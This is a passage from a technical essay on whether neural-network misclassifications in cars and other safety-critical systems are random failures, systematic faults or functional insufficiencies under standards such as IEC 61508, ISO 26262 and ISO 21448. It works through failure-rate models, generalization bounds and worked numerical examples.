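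Defenders of failure rates can reasonably answer the wheelchair example without calling the errors systematic. They can calculate a separate rate for each group or give dangerous cases more weight. The technical report suggests including rare but high-impact events in proportion to their risk, not their frequency. If wheelchair users made up a fifth of the test encounters, the detector's error rate would be about 20%, too high even for SIL 1.

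This worry applies more to a single average error rate than to error rates in general. But separate rates for each group help only with groups that someone has thought of. A developer who treats each misclassification as a possible design fault has a reason to search the errors for a group that nobody had listed, while one who only has to keep total errors under a limit can stop once the total is low enough.

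### Whether the usual methods work on learned weights

Standards address systematic failures with specifications, reviews and tests, which engineers developed for code that people write. A critic may object that calling a misclassification systematic is of little use if these remedies don't work on a network's learned parameters, or weights. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from people who otherwise support treating machine learning as software.

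Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual units of software. About 40% did not apply to learned components. One example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a neural network. Reviewers can walk through a neural network only if someone adapts the method they use for programs. Tests that treat the component as a closed box, such as trying values at the boundary of the permitted range, apply unchanged.

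Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, traced the difficulty to two obstacles: nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like or read a network's reasoning from its weights. They calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would still apply given each obstacle alone, weighting highly recommended methods twice as heavily as recommended ones.

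| Obstacle | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

Both obstacles apply to a neural network that detects pedestrians, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable.

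Even the tests that remain are less informative. According to the technical report, the structure of an ordinary program corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, so a set of tests that exercises every part of the program also covers much of the problem. Most learned models lack this correspondence. Developers also cannot correct one behaviour in isolation, because training examples added against one hazard affect how the network handles others. For example, adding images of wheelchairs might improve the detection of wheelchair users but also change the detection of cyclists.

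Khlaaf concedes most of this. Static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing do not transfer to learned models, and following the recommended techniques alone will not make failures improbable enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Ladkin adds that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation, the obvious alternative, is controversial for safety-related software. Guidance from a British engineering institution, the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), describes a gap between AI methods and conventional good practice that developers will have to close with "alternative safety arguments".

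One reply is to apply the old discipline to the training data. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) treats the data as part of a "new specification" that developers have to validate. For example, if a network is to learn to manoeuvre a vehicle, they should make sure the data contain no risky driving. Salay and colleagues would rewrite the standard's rules in terms of their purpose. The rule about variable names exists to make mistakes easier to notice, so the standard could require any accepted technique that makes a component clearer.

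The technical report is more detailed and describes four checks that start from the hazard analysis. In the wheelchair example, they would work roughly as follows. The developer confirms that the data include wheelchair users, because the analysis identified them as people the car might hit. The test data must also show them in all reasonable variations, such as at night, in rain or with someone pushing. These images must be numerous and diverse enough. Finally, the results must stay the same when the developer alters details that a person would consider irrelevant.

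These checks would probably have caught the fault in the example, provided the hazard analysis mentioned wheelchairs. They are less likely to catch errors without such an obvious pattern. According to the technical report itself, even well-designed data do not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

The objection undermines the usual practice of leaving systematic failures out of the failure budget. If careful development can't make a classifier's errors rare enough to neglect, there is no longer a good reason to exclude them. The label "systematic" may still be correct, since a failure can be systematic even if nobody knows how to prevent it.

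### The errors that remain

Some errors will remain however good the data is. If every one is a design fault that the developer must remove, no certifier could approve a classifier. If some may remain, certifiers would be accepting known faults, as they would under a failure rate, but without the developer having to disclose how many.

Salay and Czarnecki give the usual defence, that standards have never required perfection. Ordinary programs have bugs, so in a sense they have an error rate too. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and its principle is that enough rigour in development will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. On this reading, calling an error systematic commits the developer to making a serious effort to prevent it, but not to guaranteeing that it will never occur.

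That answers the objection that the view forbids the technology, but the two cases still differ. Most of the bugs left in a certified program are ones nobody has found, and a programmer who finds a dangerous one is expected to fix it. The developer of a classifier has a list of test images that the network gets wrong, and releases the network anyway. The classifier's remaining errors are also far more common, perhaps one in a thousand inputs. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could lower the error rate enough for the more demanding grades of the car standard.

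They recommend making the rest of the system tolerate the errors. A car could carry two pedestrian detectors with different models and different training data, and treat any disagreement between them as a warning. Engineers could also restrict the learned component to actions they know to be safe. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) follows this approach. Its quantitative analysis covers random hardware failures, while measures in the overall safety concept have to handle any uncertainty in the behaviour of the software, including its learned parts. The framework requires separate radar, lidar and camera channels for tracking objects, and each channel uses neural networks.

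But engineers need numbers to judge whether such a backup is sufficient. Suppose that a radar channel misses 1% of the people whom the camera overlooks. If the camera overlooks one person in a thousand, both channels together miss one in 100,000. If it overlooks one in ten, they miss one in a thousand. And if the radar also has trouble detecting wheelchair users, the 1% does not apply to them. The developer therefore still needs the camera's error rate, measured separately for the people whom the radar is supposed to protect.

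Khlaaf faces the same difficulty. In an illustrative risk assessment, she assigns a likelihood of between one in a thousand and one in ten to the hazard of a language model's biased output harming some groups of people. She leaves how to determine such likelihoods to later research. She objects to failure rates for components, not to likelihoods for hazards, but when a classifier's errors cause a hazard, the hazard's likelihood depends on how often the classifier errs.

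Pai describes the network that looks for "No Entry" signs as deterministic and its errors as systematic, and says that in the worst case it would miss a sign in one image after another. For the safety assessment, Pai nevertheless gives every image the same probability of a miss and treats the miss as equivalent to a random failure.

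## The view that design faults can be given a failure probability

Since the 1970s, software reliability researchers have defended assigning a probability to a systematic error, as Pai does. In their view, a design fault does not change, but nobody knows when an input will trigger it, so the triggering has a probability.

### Fixed faults and uncertain inputs

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call the word "systematic" somewhat misleading because it means only that a fault causes a failure whenever the same circumstances recur. The sequence of successes and failures that users experience is still uncertain, because nobody can predict every future input and nobody knows which untried inputs would make the program fail. They conclude that probability is as appropriate for software as for hardware. Engineers can therefore set a numerical reliability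 target for a system that may fail through worn parts, human error or design faults.

Suppose a program reads a temperature and a pressure, so that every possible input is a point in a square. A fault makes the output wrong in part of the square, called the fault's failure region. The region is fixed, but the input varies, and the program fails whenever the input falls in the region. The probability of failure is the share of inputs received in use that fall in the region, which can differ from the region's share of the square's area.

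Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, mapped the failure regions of two programs, written for an experiment, that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Starting from a known failure, he varied two inputs at a time and plotted where the output was wrong. All 30 faults he analysed occupied connected regions, often angular and elongated, rather than scattered points. A classifier's failure regions lie where its learned boundary differs from the true one.

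### Demands as coin tosses

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, put this into mathematics. The failures are systematic because whether an output is correct depends only on the input. The probability of failure on demand, *p*, is therefore the sum in Pai's formula for the error rate. Each demand is then a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes and fixed probabilities, like the toss of a biased coin. The probability that the first failure comes on demand number *k* is

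$$\Pr(S = k) = (1-p)^{k-1}\,p$$

and the average wait is 1/*p* demands. With *p* = 0.001, the first failure comes after 1,000 demands on average. The chance of a failure within the first 100 demands is nearly 10%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 without any is about 37%.

The model holds only under strict conditions. The output must depend on the current input alone, or the program must return to a known state before each demand. One demand must not affect the chance of failure on the next. Someone must notice and record every failure. The inputs in future use must also have the same distribution as those in the test or the operating records, which Ladkin and Littlewood describe as "Not merely similar; but identical".

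They illustrate the last condition with software that stops its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a special combination of inputs. Records from ordinary use will usually not contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail there, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records.

In Bishop's experiment, the intervals between failures fitted a constant failure probability when he drew each input at random. In a real reactor, though, temperature and pressure change little from one program cycle to the next. When he instead changed the inputs in small random steps, the average failure rate stayed almost the same, but failure was most likely just after an earlier failure, while the input was still near the failure region. It became less likely with every step that passed without a failure. So *p* was close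 to the long-run failure rate but did not give the probability of failure on the next cycle. A car's camera also delivers a stream of similar images, so whether failures to classify them correctly are independent has to be examined separately.

### Why the method is controversial

IEC 61508 does not give software failures a rate, but it is not entirely consistent on this subject. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that it sets a reliability target for each safety function, and that part of this target applies to the software within the function. Yet nobody has to demonstrate that the software meets it. An optional annex explains how to estimate the reliability of existing software from its operating history. According to Ladkin's 2017 book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, the annex relies on the Bernoulli model, and this approach has worked for the protection systems of British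 nuclear power plants. The aviation guidance DO-178C offers no such method because its committee judged that the methods available at the time did not give trustworthy results.

Even supporters of this view worry about its misuse. Ladkin and Littlewood had heard from assessors about developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim a safety integrity level (SIL). In one typical case, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. But an operating system's output can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so one "input" is the whole sequence of events from start-up to shutdown, including their timing. Hardly any such sequence will ever occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how the client could show that future inputs will have the same distribution as the logged ones.

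Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, go further and call the use of Bernoulli trials for software "fundamentally flawed". One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a counter on each run. It works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to give a wrong output, because the counter jumps back to zero. Its failure probability is therefore not constant. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on the next leap day.

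Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that neither example meets the conditions of the model. A trial needs a defined starting state, and a program that keeps its counter between runs has none. He contrasted it with a reactor shutdown device that resets all its memory after each command. In the leap-day example, the date is an input. Every date in the test comes before every date in future use, so the two distributions do not overlap, and no competent statistician would be confident about the result.

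Ladkin also describes a practical problem that engineers cannot solve without statistics. A colleague's company makes sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. Because the software is older than IEC 61508:2010, the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it before anyone uses the sensors in a new safety application. The rewrite would replace a program that has a long record of reliability with one that has hardly any.

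Ladkin is right that the examples show misuse of the model and not an error in it. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock without memory. Their stronger point is that engineers often cannot tell whether the model's conditions hold. Ladkin's own evidence supports them, because it shows that engineers can be unaware of an input, and they then cannot check its distribution. He recounts an experiment in which a ship's radar stopped working when the researchers jammed the GPS signal. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component took its timing from GPS.

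A frozen image classifier fits the model better than most software because it usually has no counter or other memory, so its answer to an image does not depend on earlier images. A program that tracks objects from one image to the next does have a memory. The classifier fits worse in that nobody can list everything a street camera might see, and a car that overlooks a pedestrian may leave no record of the failure. Daniels and Tudor's alternative, formal proof that a program meets its specification, also helps little when nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like.

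### Targets for learned components

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to machine learning in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They agree that learned components fail systematically, but object that engineers apply a safety function's numerical target only to random faults, even though systematic faults also make the function fail.

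Kläs and colleagues propose closing this gap by predicting how often the remaining faults will become active. They consider this especially reasonable for learned components, because many faults are likely to remain and good techniques exist for estimating how often inputs trigger them. A learned component should therefore have its own numerical target, derived from the target for the whole function.

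Their example is a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. It fails dangerously if it overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is a dangerous failure rate of at most 0.002, or one in 500 signs, with 99.99% confidence. If the developer tests the component on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. A failure rate of exactly 0.002 would produce 200 misses on average, but the limit is lower to allow for luck in the choice of images.

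Several other things affect how good the test result has to be. A driver may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside its intended conditions, and that this accounts for 0.05% of its use. On the other hand, the component may warn the car about some of its own errors, and a GPS check can detect most trips abroad. If *p*_test is the upper limit on the failure rate from the test, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most

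$$p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{warn}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,(1 - p_{\text{detect}})$$

Here *p*_out is the share of use outside the intended conditions, *p*_warn the share of misses that trigger a warning, and *p*_detect the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects. The table adds one factor at a time.

| Factor added | Highest permissible *p*_test |
|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.0020 |
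| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| Warnings accompany at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| The car detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of test images have wrong labels | 0.0015 |

The last row matters because a wrong label can hide a miss. If an image shows a stop sign but isn't labelled as showing one, the test counts a miss as a correct answer. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a miss, so label errors alone use up half of the target of 0.002. If label errors were the only adjustment, the component would have to miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

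The result is only partly statistical, because the 0.05% comes from expert judgement as well as records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs have changed. The claim of 99.99% confidence therefore depends on whether the experts were pessimistic enough, which no test on German stop signs can establish.

### A bound instead of a measurement

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, would not put the measured error directly into the hazard calculation. They propose using a generalization bound, an upper limit on the error that a classifier will make on new inputs from the same distribution as its training data. A typical bound has the form

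$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + f(H, D, \delta)$$

where *H* is the set of classifiers that training could have produced, *D* is the training data, and *δ* is the probability that the bound is wrong. If the bound is too high for the safety target, the developer adds training data, including difficult borderline cases, and calculates it again. Kaindl and Kramer caution that adding hand-picked cases can make the training data differ from the inputs in use, in which case the bound may no longer apply.

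The size of the margin *f* is a more serious problem. In the simplest textbook version, with *n* training examples and a finite number |*H*| of possible classifiers, it is

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|*H*| is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is about 3.3, which is useless because an error probability cannot exceed 1. Newer bounds are much tighter, but Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the one they discuss still differs from the measured error by orders of magnitude.

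Testing a frozen classifier on fresh images avoids most of this problem. The choice of classifier no longer depends on the test data, so *H* has one member and ln|*H*| is zero. With a million test images and *δ* = 0.05, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.0012. Kaindl and Kramer's proposal is thus more a research goal than a usable method. They hope that learned classifiers will eventually have better safety cases than ordinary software, for which developers usually don't calculate a failure probability.

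### Adding up cells

A single error rate applies to only one operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the input space into small cells so that they can estimate the profile and the errors separately. If Op_*i* is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and λ_*i* is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong, the overall probability of misclassification is

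$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Suppose that there are only three cells for images of stop signs.

| Cell | Chance of occurring | Chance of error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible sign | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 |
| Sign partly behind branches | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 |
| Sign covered in snow | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00335 |

In Kläs and colleagues' example, the total is above the target of 0.002. Snow-covered signs make up 1% of the inputs but cause about 60% of the errors, so the developer should start there. If retraining reduces the error on them to 0.05 and leaves the other cells unchanged, the total falls to 0.00185 and meets the target. In a region where 5% of signs are covered in snow and 86% are clearly visible, the retrained network's total would be 0.00383, which misses the target. The developer can calculate this without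 testing the network again, because only how often each cell occurs has changed.

Dong and colleagues use far smaller cells, each of which should contain only inputs with the same correct label. They tried the method on a challenge from Braband's employer, Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a 1 × 1 square into two classes. The closest points with different labels lay about 0.004 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing out the distribution of the collected points. They estimated the errors by testing the classifier on random points from each cell.

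The overall misclassification probability, with each cell weighted by how often it occurs, was 0.49%. An unweighted average over the cells would have been 0.30%. The weighted figure is higher because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

But the classifier got 1.8% of the points wrong in an ordinary test, nearly four times the calculated figure. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. This explanation is not fully convincing, because their method assumes that the collected data represent the operational profile, and if they do, the test error also estimates the same probability.

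The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. When a cell contains no collected points, nobody has determined the correct label, so the method uses the label the classifier gives most often there. Dong and colleagues state that this assumes the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. If the classifier gets a whole cell wrong, the method takes the wrong label as correct and calculates an error of zero. The detector that never recognises wheelchair users could have many such cells, because the developer had no images of wheelchair users.

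Images add another difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and gas tanks, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested only a sample of cells.

### Whether this is the first view under another name

For a frozen classifier, this view uses the same arithmetic as the view that misclassifications are random failures. Braband and Schäbe's test on a large sample is a series of Bernoulli trials, so a certifier would calculate the same result with Ladkin and Littlewood's model.

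Littlewood and Strigini's justification is better, however. Braband and Schäbe inferred that a classifier's decisions are random from the fact that chance affects its training. Littlewood and Strigini don't need that inference, because in their account all the randomness comes from the inputs. Their account also agrees with IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure and disagrees only with the standard's claim that nobody can predict the rate of such failures.

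A failure probability addresses only half of Khlaaf's criticism. Developers can sometimes use it to measure systematic failures, but it does not help them find design faults. Kläs and colleagues therefore require the developer to meet the target and also to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer who knows that a detector misses all wheelchair users, and can correct this by collecting more images, would have to do so even if the detector already met its target. This second requirement comes from safety law and practice and does not follow from the Bernoulli model.

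### After someone finds an error

Braband and Schäbe would accept a known misclassification as one of the errors the target allows, while Khlaaf would look for the design fault behind it. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, the error belongs to a fixed failure region, which will cause more failures until someone removes it.

Littlewood and Strigini note that if engineers knew which inputs would cause failures, they could correct the fault. Their case for probability thus depends partly on engineers not knowing the faults. The developer of a classifier knows some of them from the test images that the classifier got wrong. A failure probability is still meaningful because it is uncertain when a similar image will arrive, but the developer can no longer give ignorance as a reason for leaving the fault in place.

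Daniels and Tudor point out that test results apply only to the version tested, so any change, including correcting the fault, means starting again unless the developer can show that the old results still hold. With ordinary software, the developer may be able to show that a small repair doesn't affect the rest of the program. But retraining can change weights throughout a network and so move any of its failure regions. Dong and colleagues therefore describe a cycle in which the developer retrains the network and then reassesses it.

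Suppose the stop-sign component misses 160 of the 100,000 test images, which is too many, and the developer retrains it on those 160. The developer then needs a new sample to test it. The 160 images can no longer serve as test images because the component has learned from them, and the remaining 99,840 would make it look too good because the old version got them all right.

If the component misses only 140, it passes, because Kläs and colleagues' example allows up to 148 misses. Daniels and Tudor write that the statistical models require a test without failures, but this is true only of the simplest calculation. The test result stays valid only if the developer leaves the 140 known errors alone. The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable favours correcting them, but it lets the developer weigh the effort of a correction, which now includes another 100,000 images.

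## The view that misclassifications need a category of their own

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers malfunctions, in which a system departs from its intended function. But a driver-assistance system can also cause a crash when every part works and the code contains no mistakes, because the intended function is not good enough for the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. Some engineers think misclassifications belong under ISO 21448, and that asking whether they are random or systematic misses the main problem.

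### Insufficiencies and what triggers them

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. For example, a pedestrian detector's specification is insufficient if it doesn't include people in wheelchairs. If it includes them and the detector still misses them, the detector's performance is insufficient.

Either problem can occur without machine learning. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions manhole covers that cause false reflections in a radar that is working perfectly. Still, ISO (2022) considers such problems especially relevant to machine learning, and its overview of car standards assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448.

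An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, a specific feature of the situation that activates it. Rueß and Burton cite the example of a car in autonomous mode whose fatal crash required a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height, and its angle to the car.

The term "functional insufficiency" covers only shortcomings that can contribute to danger. If a detector mistakes a distant letterbox for a pedestrian but the car would never react to it, the misclassification is not a functional insufficiency. Developers call a shortcoming a "potential" functional insufficiency until they have established whether it can contribute to danger.

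Rueß and Burton describe the developers' task as sorting driving situations by whether they are safe and whether anyone knows it. Developers try to reduce the known unsafe situations and to discover as many unknown unsafe ones as their resources allow. If they find that low sun blinds the camera, they can change the system, restrict its use, or have it hand control back to the driver. They also have to watch for incidents after the car goes on sale.

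### Three sources of risk in one component

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a specification that is less formal than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for the system's functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance and does not need to perceive the road.

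The scope summary of ISO (2024) lists three sources of risk in AI elements: "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". Any of the three could make a car fail to detect the same pedestrian, as in these invented cases.

| What happened | Source of risk | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A worn memory chip corrupted the camera image | Random hardware error | Replace the chip |
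| A programmer's slip made the car discard detections near the edge of the image | Systematic error | Correct the code |
| The network recognises people mainly by their feet, and a parked car hid them | Output insufficiency | Retrain the network, add a sensor, or restrict the function |

The case in the last row resembles a real one that Putzer describes in his interview with fortiss. Engineers had trained a network to detect pedestrians, then made heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. The heat maps showed that the network identified people mainly by their feet. Putzer suggests adding many training images of pedestrians whose feet are out of view.

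### From a gap in the data to an injury

ISO/PAS 8800 contains a cause-and-effect chain for AI errors, a set of root cause classes, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Developers use this causal model to derive safety requirements and choose countermeasures. The model extends the one in ISO 21448, in which a triggering condition makes a component's functional insufficiency produce an output insufficiency. That output insufficiency can make the vehicle behave dangerously, alone or together with output insufficiencies in other components.

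*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives a research version that starts earlier, with the reasons why a trained model is insufficient. Using Burton's model for the early steps and ISO 21448 for the later ones, the pedestrian whose feet are hidden could be harmed as follows.

1. The developer collects few training images of pedestrians whose feet are out of view.
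2. The trained network relies too heavily on feet, which is the insufficiency.
3. A woman steps into the road behind a parked car that hides her feet, which is the triggering condition.
4. The network reports no pedestrian. This wrong output is an error in Burton's model and an output insufficiency in ISO's.
5. A later processing step, such as a plausibility check, does not correct the error. Only now does Burton speak of a safety-related failure.
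6. The car does not brake.
7. The driver is looking at a phone and does not brake either, so the car hits the woman.

The last step can have a chain of its own. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. A different condition, perhaps the driver's sunglasses, may trigger an insufficiency in that camera too. The crash then requires an inattentive driver and both triggering conditions at once.

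The Uber crash in Tempe also involved more than pedestrian detection. According to 2022 slides by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, the safety driver did not notice that the system was failing, the company did not supervise the driver adequately, and regulators had not settled who was accountable for the safety of automated driving.

Burton's model shows where developers can intervene. They can remove the cause by collecting more images, or accept that some errors will remain and stop them from affecting the brakes. The model leaves out faults in the computer and software that run the network, because Burton thinks existing functional safety standards can handle those.

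### A contract instead of a full specification

Burton argues that nobody can specify the correct output for every input of a realistic machine learning system. Developers should therefore write the safety requirement as a contract:

$$\text{for every input } i: \quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

*A* is a set of assumptions about the surroundings, *M*(*i*) is the output of the machine learning system, and *G* is what the system guarantees when the assumptions hold. Developers have to decide who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be out of view, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. They can also require that errors be spread evenly over different classes of input, which would rule out the detector that misses every wheelchair user, provided someone had listed wheelchair users as a class.

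Since nobody can check the contract for every input, Burton settles for a probability. If Pr(*i*) is the probability of input *i*, the system is acceptably safe when

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\text{ and }G(i,M(i))} \Pr(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} \Pr(i)} \ge AC$$

where *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability that the system keeps its guarantee.

Suppose a detector has 10,000 equally likely encounters with pedestrians, and the contract assumes that their feet are visible. Their feet are visible in 9,000 encounters, and the detector misses 18 of these pedestrians. It meets its guarantee in 99.8% of these encounters, so it passes if *AC* is 99.5%. It misses 400 pedestrians in the other 1,000 encounters, but those misses don't count because the assumption doesn't hold. Over all 10,000 encounters, it misses about 4.2% of pedestrians.

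A developer could therefore meet almost any target by moving the difficult cases into the assumptions. Burton guards against this by requiring a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and continue to hold in use. Nobody could make that argument for this detector if it were used on a street lined with parked cars.

### The German rule on uncertainty

The German standards association VDE publishes the VDE-AR-E 2842-61 rules for autonomous systems in any industry. *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems* (2021) describes a development life cycle modelled on IEC 61508. A later part, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), covers the individual technologies in such a system.

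Putzer, who played a leading role in writing the rules, treats uncertainty-related faults as a category in addition to random and systematic ones. He told medizin&technik that an autonomous system still has ageing parts, human mistakes, and random and systematic faults, which engineers can deal with in familiar ways.

Under the process that Putzer and Wozniak describe in the white paper behind the rules, engineers give the developers of the AI part a set of requirements and a level of trustworthiness that it must reach. The developers follow a process designed for their type of AI and deliver the part with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", a value that expresses how trustworthy their methods and measurements have shown it to be. Putzer and Wozniak left the definition of this indicator to later papers, so in 2020 it had the same gap as λ_AI.

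Under ISO 21448, the classification depends on whether anything departed from the intended function, whatever the technology, whereas Putzer's category applies only to AI. A radar misled by a manhole cover has a functional insufficiency, but it has an uncertainty-related fault in Putzer's sense only if AI interprets its signal.

### Nothing to compare the output with

The best argument for a separate category is that part of the specification is missing. Putzer and Wozniak point out that in ordinary software, engineers attach requirements to each unit of code and can trace between the two. A neural network has no such explicit requirements, because they are implicit in its training data.

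Rueß and Burton call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified a "semantic gap". They give three reasons for it. The system's surroundings are too complex and unpredictable to describe in full, the system itself is complex, and it takes over decisions that people would make by intuition or ethical judgement. A programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would face the same gap, so it comes partly from the task rather than from the use of machine learning.

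If a detector misses a person 80 metres away who is mostly behind a hedge, someone has to decide whether it should have detected that person before anyone can say it failed. If the requirement doesn't cover such cases, nothing counts as an error and there is no deviation to trace to a fault. This problem doesn't arise when a relay welds shut, because everyone knows what it should have done, or when a programmer makes a slip, because a colleague can compare the code with the requirement.

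This would also explain how a well-run project can produce a dangerous car. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. If that function was to report whatever the trained network detects, the network that looks for feet has not departed from it.

### Does the old question return?

One objection to a separate category is that a functional insufficiency is just a systematic fault. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that it could be interpreted that way. The network's reliance on feet came from its training data, so the resulting misses fit the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure. Burton's causal model is also adapted from an older one, in which a fault leads to an error and the error to a failure. Burton's version replaces the fault with an insufficiency.

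Gaps in specifications are not new either. They were the most common source of incidents in the British study of control systems, and engineers working to IEC 61508 have always counted such failures as systematic. The standard allows no third category. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so the maker of a factory machine could not simply appeal to it.

A more practical objection is that creating a new category does not settle what a certifier should accept. The detector that misses all wheelchair users clearly has a functional insufficiency, but someone still has to decide whether it may be used on the road.

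ISO 21448 uses acceptance criteria for this decision. Burton reads the standard as requiring numerical criteria, though ISO's definition also permits qualitative ones, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. One of ISO's numerical examples is at most one accident in a given number of kilometres, a limit developers would derive from traffic statistics. Burton says they can then divide such a target among parts of the system.

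For example, suppose the limit is one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 kilometres. At most one in 10,000 encounters may then end in a collision. If other safeguards catch 99% of the detector's misses, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 100. This allowance is in effect a failure budget, and proponents of the first three views would disagree about it as they do about a budget under IEC 61508.

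The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* likewise accepts that a perception component may sometimes miss an object altogether, and its safety model includes such misses as failures with a probability. Because data are scarce, the framework also aims to quantify how uncertain the estimated probabilities are.

### A separate job

ISO answers the charge of renaming by saying that functional insufficiencies need different measures, which complement those of ISO 26262. This is convincing because the measures change the work a team has to do. A team that looks only for malfunctions has no reason to ask what happens on a street full of parked cars. ISO 21448 requires teams to search for triggering conditions, including unknown ones, and to keep searching after the car is on sale.

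Supporters of a separate category can also reply that calling an incomplete specification a systematic fault suggests that developers can complete it. Engineers can correct a mistaken requirement once they discover it, but nobody will ever finish writing down what pedestrians look like, so developers need a way to manage the gap. They can restrict where the system operates, add safeguards, monitor the cars in use, and estimate the risk that remains.

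But developers could do all this without adding a third kind of failure. Kläs and colleagues already propose much of it, and they call the errors of learned components systematic. The separate category is therefore more useful for dividing up the work than for explaining what misclassifications are.

Even that division can be hard to apply. Suppose the people who label the training images mark 500 wheelchair users as cyclists, and the network learns to do the same. The wrong labels are a development mistake, much like a programmer's, but they result in a network whose performance is insufficient. ISO accepts that developers may need both standards when they work out requirements. Whichever they use, they would have to correct the labels, retrain the network, and check whether it now recognises wheelchair users.

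## Whether each error has a cause that redesign can remove

If a network classifies wheelchair users as cyclists because its training data was mislabelled, the remedy is to correct the labels and retrain it. IEC 61508 assumes that every systematic failure has a removable cause of this kind. Researchers can test whether misclassifications have such causes by changing the training, repeating it and counting the errors.

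### Groups of errors with a common cause

One sign that errors have a removable cause is that the inputs a network gets wrong have something in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes networks for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays that had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The networks therefore often made mistakes on patients without a drain.

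Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how often software can find such error groups. They built 1,235 test cases. In each, a model did badly on a known group for one of three reasons: inputs of that kind were rare in the training data, a misleading feature tended to accompany the correct answer, or many of the labels were wrong. Their program, Domino, found 36% of the groups, while earlier programs found at most 23%. So a developer who searches for a cause and finds none can't conclude that none exists.

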